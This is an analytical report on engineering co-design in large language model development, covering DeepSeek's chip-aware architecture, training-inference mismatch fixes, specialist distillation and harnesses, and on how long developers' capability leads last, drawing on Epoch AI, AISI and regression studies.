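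Later reports differ on how much replay matters. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change for stable reinforcement learning in a mixture-of-experts model, and notes that routing still differed after its developer had adjusted numerical precision. *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system, reports a test of replay on a Qwen model of the same design and size as Ma and colleagues'. Replay cut the mismatch by about 38%, but rewards rose along the same path with or without it. Mismatch may therefore cause a collapse only in combination with other settings. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes another training system, adds that replay may do little when sampling and training run asynchronously, because the mismatch then has other causes as well.

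### Redesigning both engines together

Another approach is to make the engines produce exactly the same results. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed in September 2025 that a model's output can depend on how many other requests the engine is processing. Batch size affects which kernel (the small program that carries out one operation on the chip) the engine uses, and therefore the order in which numbers are added. The company wrote kernels that always add in the same order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a Qwen model then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, though the first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%.

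Making one engine's results consistent doesn't make them match another engine's. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) runs both engines on the same model code, with kernels that keep a fixed order. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) also shares kernels between the engines, which required switching off some of the sampling engine's speed-ups. Sharing kernels is full joint redesign, because neither team can then replace a kernel without the other. The loss of speed is shrinking, if the near-normal speed claimed in the title of *Detent* (2026) holds up in wider use.

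Most developers can probably avoid that problem by using the local fixes, which are public and easy to adopt. In Miles, for example, replay is a single setting. But a rival that copies a reinforcement-learning algorithm still needs to know that such settings matter, because without them training may collapse after 60 steps and make a sound algorithm look worthless. Copying the preparation of the base model takes more work, because it requires suitable data and further training, and the rival can't judge the result until it has also run reinforcement learning.

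## What developers' own reports show about parallel work and co-design

All the parts of a full-size model have to work together, on particular chips and by a deadline. Developers' engineering reports describe how they manage this, but include few controlled comparisons. DeepSeek's unusually detailed reports describe a model fitted closely to the company's chips, and a way of dividing post-training among groups that work almost independently.

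### A model built around slow connections

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with export rules. The connections between the eight chips in a server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of the usual 900. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, report that a chip can send in practice about 160 gigabytes a second to others in its server and 40 to other servers. They designed several parts of the model around this four-to-one ratio.

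The clearest example of co-design is how the router chooses experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts spread over eight servers, and the router picks eight of them for every token. If each of the eight is on a different server, the token crosses the slow network between servers eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the network once for each server, and faster connections within the server carry it to the right chips. If one crossing takes time *t*, the limit cuts the worst case from 8*t* to 4*t*. The usual saving is smaller, because eight experts picked at random would be on about 5.3 servers on average.

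The limit means the router must sometimes skip a high-scoring expert, so network speed helped determine the model's answers as well as how fast it runs.

DeepSeek wrote the software that moves tokens between servers to suit both the router and the network. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a token could use an average of 3.2 experts on each server without slowing the transfer, so the same traffic would support

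4 × 3.2 ≈ 13 experts

per token. An architecture team could raise the number from eight to 13 without making the network team do anything. Beyond that, the two teams would have to work together.

Even with the limit, moving tokens took about as long as computing on them. Chips that alternated between the two would have spent about half their time waiting, so DeepSeek designed a training schedule that has them do both at once.

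The number format also depended on the chip. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format that takes half the memory of BF16 and in theory doubles the speed. FP8 covers a small range, so one unusually large number can cause the numbers scaled with it to be rounded more coarsely. To limit this error, DeepSeek gave each group of 128 values passing between layers its own scale. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up FP8 products, and in a test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms, where it could also apply the scales with little extra computation. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that with BF16.

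DeepSeek's network layout suited the way tokens travelled. The company built eight parallel networks, one for each chip position in a server. This design needs only two layers of switches to connect up to 16,384 chips and costs about $4,400 per connection, compared with about $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network. Data can change networks only by passing through another chip inside a server, but traffic to the model's experts avoids most of this inconvenience because a token goes first to the chip in the same position on the target server and only then to the chip that holds the expert.

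DeepSeek-V3's attention design would be useful on almost any chip. When a model writes an answer, it keeps a cache of results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. DeepSeek-V3 compresses this cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. At 100,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 7 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V3, 33 in Qwen and 52 in Llama.

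DeepSeek puts the full training run at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. It attributes the low cost to designing the algorithms, software and hardware together. But it did not train a comparison version without co-design, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from co-design rather than from ideas that would have helped anyway.

### An optimiser that clashed with an attention design

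A developer that copies a co-designed architecture can also inherit the dependencies between its parts. In 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed Kimi K2, combined DeepSeek-V3's attention design with a different optimiser, Muon.

Attention scores each earlier token by taking the product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from the earlier one. Under Muon, these scores grew so large that they could have destabilised training. The usual remedy is to normalise the queries and keys before multiplying them, which bounds the scores.

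That remedy didn't fit DeepSeek's design. The cache holds a short compressed vector *c* for each token, and the key is *Wc*, where *W* is a matrix of learned weights. For a query *q*, the score can be rearranged as

*q* · (*Wc*) = (*W*ᵀ*q*) · *c*.

The serving software can therefore adjust the query once and compare it directly with the compressed vectors, without building the full keys. Normalising the keys requires building them, which would lose much of the benefit of compression.

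Moonshot therefore devised a third method, called QK-Clip. It watches the largest scores during training and, when they pass a limit, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. Suppose the limit is 100 and the largest score is 400. Halving both sets of weights multiplies the score by

½ × ½ = ¼,

which brings it back to 100. The correction happens only in training, so the serving software stays the same.

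DeepSeek later adopted Muon too, but not QK-Clip. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on its next generation of models, the new attention design allows queries and cached entries to be normalised directly. Whether a model trained with Muon needed QK-Clip therefore depended on its attention design.

### What it costs to replace a part

DeepSeek-V4 also shows how one change can require others across the stack. Its two models, Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and Flash (284 billion), can both handle a million tokens at once. At that length, Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs. To achieve these reductions, DeepSeek changed several parts of the V3 design.

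| Change from DeepSeek-V3 | Consequences for other parts |
|---|---|
| Muon replaces AdamW for most parameters | Muon needs whole matrices, but the old software split them among chips, so DeepSeek wrote a new way to divide the work |
| Attention reads a compressed version of the text | The serving cache broke the assumptions of standard software, and DeepSeek designed a new cache and kernel together |
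| Wider connections carry information between layers | Memory use and traffic between chips rose, so DeepSeek wrote new kernels and adjusted the training schedule |
| The router no longer has a limit on servers per token | DeepSeek redesigned how it spreads the model over chips |
| Prediction of several tokens at a time stays the same | None |

The reported overhead is small. The new division of work for Muon typically increased memory use for the parameters outside the experts by less than 10%, and the wider connections lengthened a stage of the training pipeline by 6.7%. Most of the burden of coupling was probably engineers' time, which is not recorded in the report. DeepSeek has published some of this software, including a fast kernel for expert layers, so followers can avoid part of that work.

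The engineers also took care to keep old interfaces working. They rescaled Muon's updates to reuse learning rates chosen for AdamW. They stored the expert weights in a 4-bit format during post-training to make the finished model cheaper to serve. The conversion they chose from this format to 8 bits is lossless, so the existing 8-bit training software needed no modification. During reinforcement learning, the model writes sample answers using the same 4-bit weights that users will get, which narrows the gap that Qi and colleagues described between the model as trained and the model as served.

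DeepSeek also wrote kernels that give identical results in pretraining, post-training and serving. Thinking Machines Lab's first attempt at consistent results reduced throughput by more than half, but DeepSeek reports that its own kernels add very little overhead. To build them, it had to replace Nvidia's standard matrix multiplication library throughout, which few smaller developers would have the resources to do from scratch.

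Some consequences were harder to foresee. DeepSeek-V3 trained without any rollbacks to an earlier saved version, but DeepSeek-V4 had sudden jumps in loss that returned even after rollbacks. The team traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. One fix was to choose experts using slightly older parameters than the rest of the network, which weakened the link between the router and the layers around it. This added about 20% to training time while it was on, so the software turned it on only after a jump in loss and later turned it off. The other fix was to cap certain values at 10. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either works. V4 was also larger than V3 and differed in many ways, so the report doesn't establish which change caused the jumps.

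### One model on several kinds of chip

A design tuned to one chip can still run on others. Anthropic serves its Claude models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so the trained model is portable. But the company's September 2025 post-mortem of three faults, which had worsened some answers over the preceding weeks, shows that portability also creates difficulties.

One fault sent some requests to servers set up for longer inputs. A second, a configuration error on servers with Google's chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from the compiler, which translates software into instructions for a chip. On Google's chips, two steps in choosing the next token used different numerical precision, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out. The faults affected each platform differently, so users' complaints seemed inconsistent and engineers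 took longer to find the causes. Developers have to tune and test another version of the serving software for each new type of chip, even though the model's parameters stay the same.

DeepSeek tested its fast expert kernel on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. On ordinary serving work, it was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives that handled communication separately. DeepSeek also derived a simple target for chip makers from this work. For the Pro model, each gigabyte per second of network speed is enough to support 6.1 trillion operations per second, and beyond that point a faster network brings little. A chip maker can design to this figure without knowing anything else about the model. But the figure depends on the size of the model's experts, so a different architecture would need a different balance.

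### Specialists trained apart and then combined

Post-training offers more room for separate work. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek divided it by subject and then combined the results:

1. Each specialist starts as a copy of the same base model and trains on examples from its own field, such as mathematics, coding or the use of tools.
2. Reinforcement learning improves each specialist with rewards designed for its field.
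3. A single student model writes answers to questions from all the fields.
4. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist.

DeepSeek combined more than ten specialists in this way, including versions trained to reason at different lengths. In Baldwin and Clark's terms, each specialist is a separate option, because the developer can retrain a disappointing mathematics model without changing the coding model. The final steps are a form of distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, though here both models belong to the same developer.

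The student minimises a weighted sum of its differences from the specialists,

*w*₁D(student, specialist 1) + *w*₂D(student, specialist 2) + …,

where each *w* is a weight and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they are identical.

The formula shows when combining should work well. If only one specialist matters for a given question, the student can copy it. If two specialists with equal weight disagree, the student ends up in between. Suppose the next token must be A or B, and one specialist gives A a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.2. The lowest possible total comes when the student gives A a probability of

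√(0.9 × 0.2) / (√(0.9 × 0.2) + √(0.1 × 0.8)) = 0.6,

which matches neither specialist. Teams can therefore work apart most safely in fields that rarely overlap, like competition mathematics and creative writing. A request for a polite explanation of a program draws on several fields at once, so somebody has to decide which specialist should prevail.

Other developers combine specialists in different ways. The Canadian company Cohere built Command A, a 2025 model, by merging the specialists' parameters directly. Merging takes almost no computation, but the specialists must come from the same base model. Xiaomi distilled specialists into one model for MiMo-V2, much as DeepSeek did. FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, goes furthest towards separate development. Its experts are trained separately, on data that the data owners need not share, and are later combined into a single mixture-of-experts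 model.

DeepSeek has moved towards greater separation in post-training. DeepSeek-V3.2 also used specialists, but included a stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects. DeepSeek-V4 replaced that stage with distillation. DeepSeek claims that this largely avoids the performance loss common with merged parameters or mixed training, but its account of the method gives no scores for the specialists before distillation or the student model after it. The claim is plausible, since the company chose the method for its main product, but the size of any remaining loss is unclear.

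The specialists also have shared dependencies, even when separate teams train them. They all start from one base model, so replacing it means retraining them all, though the data and rewards can be reused. They must use the same tokeniser as the student, because the method compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The final distillation needs all the specialists to be available at once, and DeepSeek wrote special software to load them in turn from shared storage.

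A developer organised this way gets much of the speed of modular work without making its product easier to copy in parts. DeepSeek published the parameters of the combined models. A rival can download these models and use them or train them further, but it can't take out the mathematics specialist and add it to another model.

### How a change gets into the main run

Teams can divide up pretraining research, but not the final run. DeepSeek tries each technique extensively on small models, does a little tuning at large scale, and then puts everything into a single full run. It tested FP8 on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it on one of 671 billion. For a similar purpose, the Olmo 3 team ran rounds of integration tests, and Hugging Face made it a rule to add proven changes to its SmolLM3 design one at a time.

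Small test runs can miss faults that appear only in the full-size arrangement. Even for SmolLM3, which has just 3 billion parameters, Hugging Face had to restart training after about 1 trillion tokens. The software that split the model across chips had given each chip in a group the same random seed. The architecture, data and schedule were sound, but the small test runs had not combined them with that way of splitting the model.

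Staff from different teams also have to work together before the final run. Zhao and colleagues credit FP8 training to close collaboration between DeepSeek's infrastructure and algorithm teams. This fits the technical details, since the format's accuracy depended on a quirk in how the chip added numbers. An algorithm team that treated the chip as a finished module would not have known about the quirk, and an infrastructure team couldn't have judged on its own how much error the model would tolerate.

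*K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six fully open models from the LLM360 project, which is unrelated to Kimi K2. Four of them, with 3.7 billion to 36 billion parameters, were trained with the same recipe on the same 22 trillion tokens, a much larger scale than that of the pretraining experiments described earlier. Three of the four are dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. The largest is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 4 billion parameters per token. Once adjusted for their different levels, the four loss curves are nearly identical. The mixture of experts matches the dense 32-billion-parameter model or comes within a few points of it on every test, while using about one-seventh as many parameters per token.

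Here the architecture behaved much like a module. The team replaced dense layers with experts, kept the data and recipe, and got the saving in computation it would have hoped for. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the dense model took

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ operations

to pretrain, about 400,000 times the budget of the crossed experiment with recipes and datasets. But the team adjusted hyperparameters together across the sizes, and it chose a recipe that would suit both designs. A developer that took a dense model's recipe from elsewhere and added experts to it might not do as well.

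### Failed attempts and missing comparisons

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a cost of $5.6 million, which covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and test runs on architecture, algorithms and data. Most of the cost of finding compatible parts would appear in those earlier tests. A developer that tried twenty combinations before one worked could therefore report the same cost for its final training run as a developer that succeeded on the first try.

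Developers seldom report combinations that failed. DeepSeek reported one involving LogFMT, a number format that spaces its values logarithmically. On models of about 7 billion parameters, the 8-bit version was more accurate than FP8. But converting numbers to and from LogFMT would have added 50% to 100% to the time for communication between chips, so DeepSeek dropped it. Testing accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem. If most developers have discarded many such ideas without reporting them, published reports make the parts of a stack look more compatible than they are.

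Published models are also hard to learn from because developers change so many parts at once. Before post-training, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model beat DeepSeek-V3.2 on most tests with less than half the parameters. DeepSeek credits improvements in architecture, data and training together, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The much larger Pro model scored lower than DeepSeek-V3.2 on BigCodeBench, a programming test (59.2 compared with 63.9), and DeepSeek doesn't trace that drop to any one part in its report.

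These difficulties are even greater for the leading commercial developers, which publish less. *K2-Horizon* points out that even developers who release their models' parameters rarely release the data, the intermediate versions or the reasons for their decisions. The most detailed evidence therefore comes from firms that chose to be open, and some of them worked under unusual constraints. DeepSeek, for example, had slow connections and strong reasons to design around them. A developer with faster hardware may have needed less co-design, or may have done just as much without reporting it.

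### How separable the harness is from the model

Harnesses are easier to examine because outsiders can often read their source code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares eleven of them, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Most are programs that let a model work on software. The paper identifies seven subsystems, which run the working loop, communicate with the model, provide tools, manage memory, control permissions, coordinate several agents and accept extensions.

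The smallest harness in the study, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model a single tool, the command line. Its developers report results in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The figures come from different models and dates, so they are weak evidence about the harness itself, but they suggest that a capable model needs little from a harness to solve a well-defined problem. Barbaste and colleagues found that the larger systems' extra code went mostly into safety, error recovery, cost control and extensibility.

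Harnesses are also becoming interchangeable. OpenHands, an open-source system, can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI in place of its own working loop. Omnigent, from the software company Databricks, coordinates eleven harnesses through one interface. In another experiment that Barbaste and colleagues cite, an automated process improved a simple harness until it reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and the improved harness also helped models from other families. Most of the gain came from changes to tools, memory and the software connecting them to the model, not from changes to its instructions alone. If such gains carry over widely, a developer can't expect a good harness to keep it ahead for long.

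DeepSeek-V4 is not fully separable from the harness it runs in. DeepSeek trained the model to request tools in a particular format, which reduced errors, so a harness that uses another format may lose some of that benefit. The way the harness labels messages also affects whether the model's earlier reasoning is kept. When DeepSeek's software recognises that the model is using tools, it keeps all the earlier reasoning so that the model can continue a long task without redoing it. In an ordinary conversation, it discards the old reasoning when the user writes a new message. Some harnesses, such as Terminus, pass tool results to the model as user messages, so the software may treat a long task as a conversation and discard the reasoning. DeepSeek recommends turning the reasoning mode off for these harnesses.

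The same model performs differently in two harnesses that both appear compatible with it, which complicates comparisons between developers. DeepSeek tested its models on programming tasks with its own harness, which offers only a command line and a file editor and allows up to 500 steps. A customer using a different harness might see better or worse results.

Training can tie a model even more closely to its harness. Barbaste and colleagues mention Lingma SWE-GPT, whose developers trained a model together with the process it would follow to fix software. DeepSeek went beyond matching formats and moved some of the harness's work into the model. Developers usually use a separate small model for the small jobs a chatbot does before answering, such as deciding whether to search the web, and that model has to process the whole conversation again. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4 to do these jobs itself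 when it receives special tokens, so it can reuse the cache it has already built. Users wait less for the first word, and DeepSeek no longer has to maintain the extra model. However, changing how the chatbot decides to search may now require retraining the main model.

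## How long leads last and what explains them

Researchers measure how long a developer's lead lasts by comparing models' test scores and release dates, because engineering reports describe how developers fit their stacks together but not how long a good stack keeps them ahead. By most such measures, leads have been short since early 2024, though how short depends a good deal on the method.

### The record since GPT-4

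Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the lead by June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead among them was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

These are the leads of individual models, and a developer's lead lasts longer when one of its models replaces another at the top. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 overtook it, so the company was ahead for 194 consecutive days. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI also led from June 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, and again from December 2025 to the end of the record in June 2026.

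A developer that keeps replacing its own best model can stay ahead for a long time even if a rival is close behind. The same scores show how long the nearest rival took to match each recent top score.

| Leading model | Score | First rival at about that score | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.4 | GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 days |
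| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.3 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 days |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place by one point. Epoch AI's table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, with an uncertainty range of about 158 to 170 for each model. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

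### What counts as catching up

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by more. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI measured their lag as follows:

1. Find the best open-weight model released by that day.
2. Find the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.
3. Count the time between the two dates.

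To allow for noise, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag on this test was four months, or six if the open-weight model's score has to be higher than the closed model's.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, shows how the stricter version works. It scored 151.6. The first model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months on the day Kimi K2.6 came out. The lag then grew by a day every day, and by the end of May it was more than six months.

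Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on the index. The 2026 average was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, so the gap may not have widened. OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a gain of roughly 8 points, so four months is probably a low estimate of the lag. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones.

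The lag is longer when models are grouped by country. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in one field, carrying out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports results on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research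 found a similar lag of about 5.7 months.

This kind of lag is measured from the release of a model that followers have already matched, so a sudden advance by the leader doesn't change it at first. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had matched a model from February, but AISI warns that this result doesn't predict how soon an open-weight model will match the April ones. If none did until January 2027, the lag would be nine months. AISI and its American counterpart later tested a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder.

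### Leads that release dates hide

All these estimates start from release dates, which can misrepresent who is ahead. Suppose one developer finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while a rival finishes an equally good one in March and releases it in April. The rival appears to be a month ahead but is actually two months behind.

In the case of Mythos, a rival or customer who saw only Anthropic's generally available models would have underestimated the company's position. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) pointed out in the spring that Anthropic's own engineers could use the model for any work, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on a version of the index built from cyber tests.

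Public records probably understate leads more often than they overstate them, because developers with the strongest models have more reason to withhold them, for both safety and commercial advantage. The records can overstate a lead if followers hold back their best models.

### Separating computation from know-how

A lead can come from using more computation or from using it better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two with data on 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

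ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log *c* + δ + ν + ε

- *y* is the model's score, corrected for guessing. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer (the log-odds).
- *c* is training computation, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. β is the effect of a tenfold increase.
- δ depends on when the developer released the model, and captures progress that all developers share.
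- ν depends on the developer, and captures any consistent advantage over others with the same computation and release period.
- ε is whatever remains for the individual model, and β₀ is a constant.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the computation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

e^0.79 ≈ 2.2,

which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect by β converts it into computation. For example, models from the last third of the period had log-odds 0.69 higher than those from the first third, at equal computation and for the same developer. That is equivalent to

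10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5

times as much computation.

| Source of difference | Equivalent in computation |
|---|---|
| Shared progress, first to last period | 7.5× |
| Major developers compared with small ones | 2.3× (DeepSeek) to about 61× (Microsoft and Nvidia) |
| Models of the same developer, 90th compared with 10th percentile | 41× |
| Growth in actual computation, top model of first period to top model of last | about 5,000× |

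Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computation because of the result in the last row. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the best score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by about 2.5 in log-odds. More computation added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between developers 0.3. Lower model efficiency subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to other OpenAI models than Llama 2 70B was relative to other Meta models.

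Know-how matters more below the frontier. From early 2023, the computation a major developer needed to reach a score of about 15% fell 50-fold. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally.

### How much the regression can support

The regression can't show whether the parts of a stack are separable, because its equation is additive in logarithms and so assumes that gains from computation, shared progress and a developer's own methods always multiply, like the 2 × 3 = 6 in Gundlach and colleagues' example. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change over time in the effect of computation. But separate estimates of β were 1.10 for major developers' smaller models and 0.47 for their larger ones. With those values, an advantage of 0.8 in log-odds is worth about 5 times the computation among small models and about 50 times among large ones, a difference hidden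 by using a single multiplier for each developer.

The figures for computation are also doubtful. Developers of closed models rarely publish their parameter and token counts, so the figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is an outside estimate. It is eight times Epoch AI's own speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4, which came out months later. The results attribute most of the improvement to scale and make GPT-4.5 look inefficient, as they would if its computation had been overestimated. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the contribution of computation would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 but would still account for most of the improvement.

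When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the top model of the last period. They give its computation as 10^25.8 operations, about 19 times Epoch AI's figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴. They probably counted all of the model's parameters, which are about 18 times as many as it uses for any one token. With Epoch AI's figure and the same β, extra computation would explain about 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, not 1.5. The finding that scale dominates is therefore less secure for open-weight models than for the largest closed ones, and DeepSeek's developer effect of 2.3× is probably too low.

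High developer effects don't necessarily reflect better training methods either. The smallest model from a major developer to pass 15% was Nvidia's Minitron 4B. At 10^21.4 operations, a model with 4 billion parameters can have trained on only

10^21.4 / (6 × 4 × 10⁹) ≈ 100 billion tokens.

Nvidia managed with so few because it made Minitron by shrinking a larger model, and the formula doesn't count the computation that went into that larger model. Mertens and colleagues include access to good teacher models in their definition of "secret sauce". A rival that learned the method but had no such model couldn't get the same result.

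The estimates for the leading firms are too imprecise to be useful. OpenAI's effect is equivalent to about 10 times the computation of small developers, Anthropic's to about 9 times and xAI's to about 13 times, but none of these effects differs significantly from zero. The evidence of a firm-specific advantage is clearest for Microsoft and Nvidia, which were not competing for the highest score.

The 41-fold spread in efficiency within firms bears most directly on modularity. If a firm's best techniques were modules that every team could add to its model, the firm's models should be about equally efficient. A wide spread suggests that know-how doesn't transfer easily even between colleagues. But a 41-fold difference in computation corresponds only to the difference between scoring 30% and 60%. Some models also have a narrower purpose, and on a mathematics test the spread was 186-fold. Counting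 every parameter of a mixture-of-experts model would also make it look much less efficient than a dense model from the same firm. These explanations could account for much of the spread, so the spread is only weak evidence that techniques are hard to transfer.

The data also end before the main effects of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of these models, including o1. With those ten added, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

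### Whether efficiency can make up for ten times less computation

Followers often have much less computation than leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay considers three ways to close such a gap: inventing better methods, copying the leader's, and training on the outputs of the leader's models. None closes the gap unless it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one, because a tenfold gap remains tenfold if both become three times as efficient.

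Epoch AI sees no reason to expect poorer developers to invent faster. Scarcity may encourage invention, because a developer with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. DeepSeek, for example, saved a great deal of memory by compressing its attention cache. But new ideas need testing, and AI developers use most of the computation they buy for experiments. The richest firms also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

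Copying helps leaders as well as followers, because leaders can read what followers publish and recruit their staff. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept advancing. Training on a leader's outputs favours the follower, but Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold, not tenfold. The essay concludes that developers with a tenth of the computation probably can't compete at the frontier, but notes that the evidence is limited.

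A tenfold gap is still compatible with a fairly short lag. If effective computation grows 30-fold a year, which is roughly the combined estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a follower reaches the leader's present level in

12 × log 10 / log 30 ≈ 8 months.

Chinese models lag by seven months on average, which is close to the lag expected from the gap in computation and the rate at which computation grows. The match is partly luck, because both the gap and the growth rate are rough estimates, but it shows that a difference in computation could produce a lag of this size without any barrier to copying.

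DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an example of a follower catching up this way. In April 2026 it scored 149.7 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as GPT-5 had scored eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 10²⁵ operations, compared with a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If those figures are right, DeepSeek roughly matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of the computation. But by April 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored more than 11 points higher.

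Using more computation doesn't guarantee a lead. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the computation used for Grok 4 is nearly eight times its estimate for GPT-5, yet Grok 4, released a month earlier, scored about three points lower on the index. Second Thoughts counts five companies that can afford to build a frontier model and judges that Meta, xAI and Google were getting poor results for their money. That seems too harsh on Google, since Gemini 3 Pro led the index in late 2025. The judgement of xAI seems better supported, since the company was using so little of one of its data centres that it was handing the capacity to Anthropic.

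### When weaker developers converge

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, take a longer view. They compare frontier models, whose developers spend exponentially more each year, with "meek" models, whose developers have a small fixed budget. Better chips and methods help both. Suppose this shared progress multiplies a meek developer's effective computation by *a* each year, and growing budgets raise the frontier developer's factor to *b*. After *t* years the gap in removable loss is

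*A*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀)^(−α) − *A*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀)^(−α),

where *C*₀ is the computation that both start with, and *A* and α describe how loss falls with computation. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap eventually closes. But it widens first. The table uses invented values of *a* = 5, *b* = 15 and α = 0.1, with a starting loss of 1.

| Year | Meek model's loss | Frontier model's loss | Gap | Years until the meek developer reaches the frontier's present level |
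|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 13.7 |

In this example, the follower takes more and more years to match each level the leader reaches. But the gap in loss between the two developers shrinks, so the lag matters less and less to anyone who cares about loss.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap also closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow. Chess illustrates both cases. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so extra computation does not help with that, but it still helps one chess program beat another.

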